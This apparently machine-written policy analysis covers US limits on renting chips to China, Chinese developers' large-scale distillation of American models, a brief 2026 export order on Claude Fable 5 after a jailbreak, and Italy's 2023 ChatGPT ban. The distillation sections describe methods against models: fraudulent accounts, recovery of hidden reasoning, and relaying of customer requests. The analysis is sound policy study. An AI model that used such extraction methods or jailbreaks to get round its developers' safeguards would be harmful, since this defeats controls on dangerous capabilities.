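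Courts could also reject part of the rule. The Bureau had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud services, which implies that it doubted it already had that power. Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale also point to signs of a split inside the government, since the Bureau's announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The Bureau still has to issue the licences and inspect the data centres.

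### Where China's computing power comes from

No public source gives a complete breakdown of China's AI compute. The table puts together the best available figures, using the H100 as the unit.

| Source of compute | Available figure | Size in H100s, by TPP | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips | Huawei's planned output for 2026 | 760,000 to nearly 1 million | Assumes that all the chips are recent, powerful types |
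| Legal imports | Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 | about 80,000 | Leaves out chips bought earlier, such as H20s and H800s |
| Smuggled chips | CNAS estimate for 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Treats every smuggled chip as an H100 |
| Rented chips | Share of all the compute China uses | a quarter to two-fifths | Estimates differ widely |

The rows cover different periods, so adding them up would not give China's total. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access to rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's estimate for the period before the rule is higher, at two-fifths.

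The gap between the two estimates for 2026 is larger than it looks. If the chips inside China equal N H100s and renting supplies a share s of the total, the number of rented chips is

N × s ÷ (1 − s)

If N is one million, a quarter means about 333,000 rented H100s and two-fifths means about 667,000. ByteDance's plans make the higher number look possible in time. If an H100 with its share of the server and cooling uses 1.5 kilowatts, 960 megawatts could power 640,000 of them, though ByteDance will surely use some of that capacity for ordinary servers.

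Goujon and Reynolds's projections for 2027 imply a similar share. If strict enforcement raised the American advantage in compute from 7:1 to 12:1 and the American total stayed the same, China would have 42% less compute (1 − 7/12). That is a larger share than the Institute for Progress expects renting to supply in 2027, perhaps because strict enforcement would also reduce smuggling.

Rented chips probably matter more to China's best models than their share of the total suggests. Much of the compute inside China comes from weaker chips that run models for users, while developers can rent the newest chips abroad in the large groups they need for training. Moonshot, for example, prefers overseas providers, and a person who knows its operations told Reuters that computing power in China could not make up for losing them.

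### The first weeks under the rule

The earliest clear effects were on plans for new capacity. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Banks froze or delayed several loans to data centres with Chinese customers, including $480 million for Aolani and $6.6 billion for Bridge Data Centres, according to VietNamNet's *Hàng loạt dự án trung tâm dữ liệu Đông Nam Á*. Operators complain that the Bureau set a deadline without explaining how to apply or check layers of customers, so the banks may lend again once they know which licences it will grant.

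Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At the November rental price of a B300, $7.19 an hour, that sum would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, more than ten times the number that reaches the limit. Based on their rated performance, those chips could do about 25 times the computing that DeepSeek reported for V3. If Moonshot cannot replace the deal, it has lost enough computing to matter for a major model.

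Bloomberg found signs that data centres in Asia had spare chips. In The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), Ronit Jain, chief executive of the start-up Liquid Compute, said that operators who had counted on Chinese customers were trying to sell their capacity to Americans. His company's index showed the price of renting a B300 falling by 7% from the end of October. But by his own account the price had already been falling in October, before the rule came out, and it was still 58% higher than a year earlier. Jain is building an exchange for trading computing power, so he has an interest in drawing attention to the market. If he is right about the buyers, the rule moves some computing power from Chinese developers to American ones.

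The evidence on Chinese models is even weaker. Reuters reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but had not. In some accounts, the cause was lost access to chips. A person who spoke to Reuters attributed the delay so far partly to American safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week.

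Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. It has since looked for chips to rent in Europe, where the 12-million limit also applies, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. These forecasts come from unnamed people, and a company that wants a licence or more government support has a reason to make its losses sound severe.

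The rule took effect on 19 November and gave existing rental customers three months before their providers needed a licence, so it could hardly have delayed a model released late that month. Better evidence should come after 17 February 2027, when the number of licences will show how much renting the Bureau still allows. Chip shipments to Vietnam and other countries outside the list of five would help show whether smugglers had found new routes. So would the price of banned chips inside China, which should rise if smugglers had not found new routes.

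The next models from Moonshot and DeepSeek offer a further comparison. Moonshot would normally release Kimi K4 in January 2027, but one person who knows the company's operations expects it around mid-2027. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. Safeguards against distillation affect both companies, but the rule on renting chips should hurt Moonshot far more. If Moonshot falls behind DeepSeek, the loss of rented chips is a likely cause, unless Huawei's chips have become much better for training.

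## Distillation of American models by Chinese developers

A Chinese developer that is short of chips can save computing power by training its model on an American model's answers. The American company has already paid to develop the model's abilities, and its chips produce the answers. American developers and officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale without permission. If they are right, some of the Chinese progress that critics cite as proof that chip controls failed came from American models.

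### What one model can learn from another

In distillation, one model, called the student, trains on answers supplied by another, called the teacher. Suppose the student cannot reliably work out how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. The teacher's answer, 47, is of little use without its working: there are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the total is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Training adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to write each of those steps. After thousands of similar examples, it may be able to solve the same problem for 7 and 11, or count the customers on two overlapping lists.

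A developer without a teacher model can use reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did for R1, but the student model then has to find correct answers by itself. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the student needs 1/p attempts on average to produce one success, or a thousand attempts when p is one in a thousand. When p is zero, the student never produces a correct answer for training to reinforce. A teacher that can already solve the problem provides a good example almost at once.

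DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 compared distillation with reinforcement learning, using a model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. DeepSeek trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another on about 800,000 examples that its own larger models had helped to produce. The reinforcement learning copy solved 47% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition, the distilled copy 73%, and R1 itself 80%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation improved small models more and with less computing power, but that going beyond the best existing models would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

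The student model learns only from what the teacher writes, without access to its weights. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested how much a student can learn this way in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often judged the results as good as ChatGPT's, but the students had mainly learned its style and improved little on tasks the examples did not cover. Students in 2026 are much stronger and can learn from a teacher's reasoning, so they probably gain more than those early models.

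Training on the answers takes little computing power. If a developer collected 23 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, it would have 46 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. At the speed of V3's pretraining, 512 H800 chips could train a model on them once in about 16 hours. But the developer must already have a good model to train, and pretraining one takes far longer.

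### What the American developers reported

DeepSeek was the first Chinese developer suspected of distilling American models. The House Select Committee on China concluded in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published in April 2025, that the company had very probably used unlawful distillation. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the same committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs.

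In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published that month, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese developers, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses and data attached to the requests, and had traced some to individual researchers at DeepSeek.

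DeepSeek had Claude write out step-by-step reasoning and grade other answers against a list of criteria. Developers can use such grades for reinforcement learning on work that a simple program cannot check, such as essays. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, probably because it expected the newer answers to improve its own model.

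The totals in Anthropic's September report were much larger. The company attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, according to NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches*. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reported that Moonshot's total for May to July was more than 23 million.

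Not all of these exchanges became training data. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting its replies as their own. Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 requests in ten days, by Anthropic's count, and kept at least some of them for training. It may have done this partly because it had too few chips to serve all its customers, and it did stop taking new subscribers that July. It might also have wanted better answers, or realistic questions for training.

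Anthropic made all these counts from its own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. It competes with the companies it accuses and has long advocated chip controls. The detail in its reports makes it hard to doubt that the distillation campaigns happened, but the number of exchanges does not measure how much they improved a Chinese model.

### The government's case

The White House also made the accusation in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote in a memo that distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

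On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a more detailed joint advisory. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the six companies named in it: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu). The agencies accused them of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies wrote that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

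The agencies said that distillation had fed the training of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and called the company's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it left out the cost of the data. But most of the American models on their list for DeepSeek did not exist when R1 came out in January 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared a month later, and GPT-5 seven months later. Only some versions of GPT-4 were old enough to have helped with the original V3 and R1. The other listed models could have contributed to the updates that DeepSeek released later in 2025.

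Moonshot also had only about five weeks to learn from Claude Fable 5, which the agencies named as a source for Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. That is too little time to pretrain a model of K3's size, but enough for post-training. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 took only a few days. Moonshot could also have collected answers from older models well before June. CyberScoop reports that the agencies listed 18 American models that Moonshot had distilled.

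The advisory is only partly independent of Anthropic's reports. The agencies repeated the observation that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and pointed to industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. They also wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies gave no direct evidence for this and did not show that the state directed the campaigns.

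A joint report of 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China went furthest. Its third finding is that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and that American companies help to supply the training data. The committees spent seven months on the inquiry, took classified briefings and consulted leading AI developers. But the companies they asked for documents were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Those companies could explain why American businesses choose Chinese models, but they are less likely to know how Chinese developers trained them. The committees' foreword relies on federal investigations for its account of the extraction, so the finding adds little independent evidence to the September advisory.

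### The denials

China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory baseless the next day. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and accused Washington of a double standard because American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Several leading Chinese developers have denied that their progress came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

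DeepSeek had answered more specifically in its paper on R1. It wrote that it had not deliberately put OpenAI's outputs into V3's pretraining data, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Any developer that trains on recent web pages will absorb some outputs from other companies' models. DeepSeek's statement covers pretraining, while most American accusations concern post-training.

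The complaint about double standards has some force. Fortune (2026) points out that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. American developers may also train on Chinese open-weight models where the licences permit it, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid what it accuses the Chinese companies of doing. These arguments bear on whether the conduct was wrong, but not on whether it happened or how much it helped.

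Beijing may take the reports more seriously than its public statements suggest. According to NDTV Profit, The Information reported that Chinese authorities have begun investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the relayed requests. Anthropic says some of those requests contained police data and a Chinese technology company's internal information, which would have reached an American company's servers.

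### What the developers did to stop it

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but such bans have had a limited effect. According to ASIS International, the House Foreign Affairs Committee found in April 2026 that Chinese users and companies had kept their access to American models through resellers and other intermediaries after American developers tightened their rules. A ban on customers from one country works only if the seller can identify them, and the Commerce Department has the same difficulty identifying who uses rented chips.

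Developers also hide their models' reasoning. Anthropic encrypts the text Claude produces while working through a problem, so customers benefit from the reasoning but can't copy it. In the earlier example, the customer sees "47" and perhaps a short explanation. This makes each exchange less useful for training a student model, but a customer who asks for a working program still receives the whole program and can train on that.

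Chinese developers found ways to recover some of the hidden reasoning, and Anthropic added further protections between late August and October. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes three measures. Anthropic restricted where stored reasoning can be used, so that older models with weaker protection cannot be used to read reasoning produced by newer ones. It trained two classifiers, programs that sort requests, to recognise attempts to extract reasoning. It also looks for patterns across accounts and has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours of a campaign starting.

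On 12 October Anthropic reported that distillers were obtaining 90% to 99% fewer tokens of reasoning than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. No outsider has audited the figure, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. It also measured stolen reasoning rather than final answers, which remain useful for training. A distiller could turn to another American company with weaker protection.

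The safeguards lose Anthropic revenue and can also affect legitimate customers. The company says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It also says its filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that could still mean up to a thousand failures per million legitimate requests. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, which can affect innocent customers too. Anthropic admits that it does not know how long the defences will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

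More controversially, the agencies recommended in the September advisory that companies give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. This would spoil the distiller's training data and make it harder for the distiller to know it had been caught. But a company cannot always distinguish a distiller from a business that sends many similar requests, and SecureWorld warns that honest customers may now wonder whether they are getting the model they paid for.

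### How much of China's progress it explains

Anthropic claims that the rapid advances of Chinese developers depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Testing this directly would require training the same Chinese model with and without answers from American models, which nobody outside the Chinese companies can do. The available evidence suggests that distillation matters a great deal for some stages of development and very little for others.

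Distillation explains least about the models' pretraining and design. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts architecture, use of 8-bit numbers and methods for coping with slow links between chips came from its own engineers and from published research. The engineers could not have learned from Claude's answers how to schedule traffic between H800s. A student model also needs broad knowledge before it can make good use of a teacher model's reasoning, and tens of billions of tokens of answers cannot replace trillions of tokens of text.

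Distillation probably explains much more about post-training, especially for coding and multi-step tasks with software tools. These abilities, which Moonshot and MiniMax sought from Claude, are expensive to develop from scratch because a single attempt can take hours and most early attempts fail. The lags measured in 2026 are shorter than the chip shortage alone would suggest, which also points to some kind of spillover. But spillover also comes from published research and hired staff, and the lags cannot show how much each contributed.

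Håvard Tveit Ihle found that Chinese models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones. Distillation could produce this gap, because a model trained on another model's answers does best on the kinds of problems those answers covered. But so could training for the public tests without any distillation, so the gap adds only weak evidence of distillation.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a stronger conclusion in September, telling an audience, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." A developer that only copied would stay behind, but Chinese companies can combine answers from several teacher models and then improve the student model with their own reinforcement learning, which may include work that the teachers' developers have not done.

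The best test will be how Chinese developers fare now that distillation has become harder. According to Tom's Hardware, The Information reported in November that the new restrictions were affecting DeepSeek. The delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is weaker evidence, because some reports attribute it to lost access to chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still close to the best American models in early November, but Moonshot could have collected its training data before Anthropic's protections were complete.

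The rule on rented chips came weeks after Anthropic's October report, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the safeguards. DeepSeek is a clearer test of the safeguards than Moonshot because it depends less on chips abroad. If DeepSeek's next models fall further behind in coding and reasoning but keep pace in general knowledge, a likely reason is that it lost access to the outputs of American models. Its move to training on Huawei's chips would more likely slow its progress in every field.

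### Selling answers while withholding chips

Chip controls make distillation more attractive, because a developer with fewer chips gains more from each experiment it can avoid. Distillation also weakens the controls, because a Chinese company that could not legally import advanced chips may still have obtained millions of answers from American models running on them. Those chips are in data centres that American companies own or rent, and the November rule does not cover chips inside the United States.

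Anthropic argues that the two policies support each other because large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. That is true of reinforcement learning, in which a student model may attempt a harvested task hundreds of times. It is much less true of training directly on the harvested answers, which 512 older chips could do within days. Tighter chip controls would limit what a developer can build with the stolen material more than they would limit the theft.

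Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that Washington's plan would worry Chinese developers. An American company can reduce distillation by checking customers more strictly, hiding more of its model's reasoning or raising prices, but each measure makes the product less useful or shrinks its market. Only withholding the model from outsiders would prevent distillation completely, because nobody can distil a model they cannot query, but the developer would then lose the revenue that pays for its next model.

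The capability also spreads beyond the company that distilled it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told The Korea Times that Chinese developers can learn from American systems and release capable open-weight models that spread around the world. Training on a model's answers does not copy Anthropic's safeguards, and Chinese developers may not add equivalent ones. An ability that Anthropic sells only to approved customers could therefore become available a few months later to people it would have refused, and no one could switch it off.

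## The June 2026 licence order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted foreigners' access to a frontier model that was already on sale. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It also offered a small group of customers Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could access either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models that night for everyone, including Americans (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

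The June 2026 licence order was the first known case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

### The jailbreak and the bargain that followed

The order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block some cybersecurity work, such as finding software flaws, so a user who got past them would have had something close to Mythos 5. According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, Amazon's warning made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos 5.

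The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about these vulnerabilities before the release, and that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too. It also said officials had given it no detailed written evidence.

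Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic's best model went offline, which makes Amazon's warning more credible, although Amazon also competes with Anthropic as a developer. Politics may have influenced the government's response. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills, which is odd if those skills were the concern. But by 1 July the administration had extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026).

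On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners". Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The order had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

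Fable 5 returned with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions in July, according to National Law Review. These terms look more like the result of a safety review than an export ban, because foreigners got Fable 5 back and Anthropic changed a product that it also sells to Americans. Days before the letter, Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessments found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions, which a private letter with no stated standard does not provide.

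### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public comment. Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department cited two provisions. One restricts exports for military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The first is a strange basis for an order covering every foreigner, including those from allied countries, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind.

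An export ordinarily means sending an item out of the country. The item can be a machine, software, or "technology", which in these rules means information needed to develop or use a controlled product. Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An engineer in California who gives controlled blueprints to a Chinese colleague has therefore exported them to China, unless the colleague is a US permanent resident.

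Whether these rules cover an AI model depends on what the government is trying to control. Rozenshtein separately considers the model's weights, its answers and the use of the running model.

The weights fit the rules best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer in Paris asks a question, and only the answer crosses the border. A licence requirement for the weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, possibly including some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the effect when they claim that a ban on foreign nationals shuts out most engineers at American developers. They base this on up to 70% of technical staff at the leading developers having been born abroad, but many people born abroad have since become citizens or permanent residents,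 whom the order did not cover.

Some answers might also count as technology. If Fable 5 explained to a foreigner how to build a controlled hacking tool, Anthropic might need a licence to send the explanation. But this theory would not cover a recipe or a meeting summary, and Commerce's letter required a licence for the models as a whole, without mentioning particular kinds of answer.

Use of the running model is the hardest to describe as an export. The Bureau had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In 2016 it also explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing about the technology. Someone who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, again suggests that existing law did not cover remote use.

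The government's best reply is that distillation makes access equivalent to a release. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to recovering a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. Engineers can do this with a lot of work, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison helps Anthropic only with foreigners inside the United States, because sending controlled object code abroad can still require a licence.

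A bigger weakness of the distillation argument is that an ordinary conversation transfers almost nothing. The risk of distillation might justify limits on bulk requests from suspected distillers, but it is a poor reason to cut off every foreign customer. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, makes a broader case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026). She points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian and military capability they exist to govern. This is a strong point about the law's purpose, but it does not settle whether sending an answer counts as releasing the model.

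On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court in Washington, arguing that cloud access is not a release. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the court may never rule on that question.

#### Why published weights are different

Export rules generally exempt software that its makers have published or distributed widely, so they generally do not cover model weights that a developer has posted for anyone to download. A licence requirement would achieve little if anyone could already download the software, and the exemption also reflects the American constitutional protection of free access to information.

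Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on the same exemption. The argument seems weaker for Fable 5 than for an open-weight model, since Anthropic had sold access widely but had not released the weights. The law thus gives Washington more power over developers that keep control of their models than over those that publish their weights. Once an American company has published its weights, a letter like that of 12 June would come too late, which is why Khawam argues for controls at other points.

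### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried a more conventional approach in January 2025. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, is best known for limiting chip exports, but it also placed export controls on the weights of advanced closed models. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations of training compute, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and 30 times the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. At the speed of V3's pretraining, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have needed about four and a half years to reach it.

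A developer would have needed a licence to send the weights of a model above the threshold to any country, and officials would have refused by default unless the destination was on a short list of allies. The rule also covered weights trained abroad in data centres built around American chips, according to National Law Review.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule because it exempted every model whose weights were public. The Bureau of Industry and Security also excluded closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model. This made sense, because there is little point in guarding a model when a rival can download a better one. But it meant that each strong open-weight release, including a Chinese one, would have freed more closed models from the control. The rule's threshold was also fixed, so as training methods improved, models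 as capable as those it first covered would eventually have fallen below it.

The Diffusion Rule dealt with the risk that a developer might move a model's weights to a foreign data centre or hand them to a foreign company, after which the US government would find it much harder to control who used them. It would not have stopped a foreigner from using Fable 5 over the internet. The June order, by contrast, cut off the foreign customers of a company whose weights had never left its control.

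Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Commerce called this a rescission, and many lawyers treated the rule as dead. Harvard Law Review, for example, said Commerce was unlikely to have classified Fable 5 under the rule's control on model weights because it had rescinded the rule. But the text was still in the official code of regulations in June 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

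According to The Vanguard USA, Commerce formally repealed the framework in November 2026, in the same document that restricted rented chips, and noted there that the framework "has never been enforced". There is therefore no record of how developers or foreign buyers would have responded to a control on weights. McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted foreigners inside the United States from its controls on emerging technology because it worried about the effect on business. The June order did not exempt them.

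### What users abroad could still reach

Foreign customers lost the best model on the market but kept several that were nearly as good. Anthropic still sold Claude Opus 4.8 and its older models, and OpenAI still sold GPT-5.5. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 also had the vulnerabilities, the order did not remove even the specific danger that prompted it.

The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that customers anywhere could download and run it. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as a response to the order. Z.ai could not have trained the model in a day, so the order can have affected at most the release date and the advertising. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model about six months older, so it was no replacement for Fable 5. A foreign customer who wanted the best available model would have done better with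 Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a much stronger Chinese alternative, came out on 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 had returned.

The usage data do not show whether customers moved to Chinese models because of the order. According to National Law Review, Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser give the same figure as a share of usage among the top models, up from under 2% in late 2024. But both sources' 61% figures describe mid-2026 in general, and most of the growth must have come before a letter sent in June. OpenRouter's data also exclude the many companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. A useful test would compare weekly usage before, during and after the 18 days, preferably separating users in the United States from those abroad.

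Other evidence of lost trust consists mostly of speeches and advertising. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that an American power to switch models off overnight would hurt both the economies that rely on them and the companies that sell them. The Japanese developer Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls. Macron wants Europe to have its own AI industry and Sakana wants customers, so neither is impartial. Buyers may still take the risk of losing access seriously when they sign their next contracts, but any effect on those contracts would take longer than 18 days to appear.

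#### How much delay the order could buy

The shutdown closed one route to China that Anthropic's own rules had not, because resellers no longer had any access to pass on.

That may have affected distillation. American agencies later named Fable 5 as a source for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released 37 days after Fable 5. The suspension left Moonshot only about 18 of those days to collect answers from Fable 5. K3 still performed well, perhaps because Moonshot already had answers from older models or because Fable 5 had contributed little.

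A permanent ban would also have stopped keeping comparable general abilities from foreigners fairly soon. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 148 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and the model scored higher than Fable 5 on the index that Raschka used. If Washington had kept the ban and stopped other American companies from selling anything as good abroad, foreigners would have had to wait about five months for a comparable model. The wait might have been longer if Moonshot relied on Fable 5's answers to build K3.1 Pro. Foreigners might also have waited longer for a model as good at cyberattacks, the ability that worried the White House, because open-weight models have tended to lag further behind on long simulated attacks than on general tests.

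### Evidence from Italy's ChatGPT ban

Economists have studied only one national cut-off in detail. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after making changes to satisfy the authority. Because the ban was sudden and covered only one country, researchers could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere.

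David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky did this in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Their method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of the ban as

(Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

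Suppose Italians' average output fell from 10 units to 6 while output elsewhere fell from 10 to 9. The method assumes that without the ban, Italian output would have changed by the same amount as output in the other countries, a fall of 1 unit. The estimated effect of the ban would therefore be a loss of 3 units.

Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ChatGPT ban and then recovered. They also compared Italy's Google searches and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, with a weighted average of other countries that had followed Italy's trend before the ban. Relative to that average, Italy's use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose significantly. The timing suggests that programmers got less done while they looked for a way back to ChatGPT, and then carried on.

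The fall in output is less certain than the rise in circumvention. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a second study by the same economists, used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. It found that less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. That result is hard to reconcile with a loss of half of all output. The evidence on circumvention comes from searches and Tor traffic, so the GitHub results do not affect it.

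Italians could get around the ChatGPT ban by appearing to be in France, where the service still worked. This didn't work for the Fable 5 shutdown because Anthropic had switched the model off in every country. If Anthropic had been able to block foreigners while still serving Americans, it would have kept its domestic customers, but foreign users could have tried to pass as Americans or bought access from one.

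## Models their developers held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but published only a small version. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It published two larger versions in May and August while looking for signs of misuse.

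Others needed about six months to catch up. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. That month OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most kept their versions private, but the delay could last only until one capable group published.

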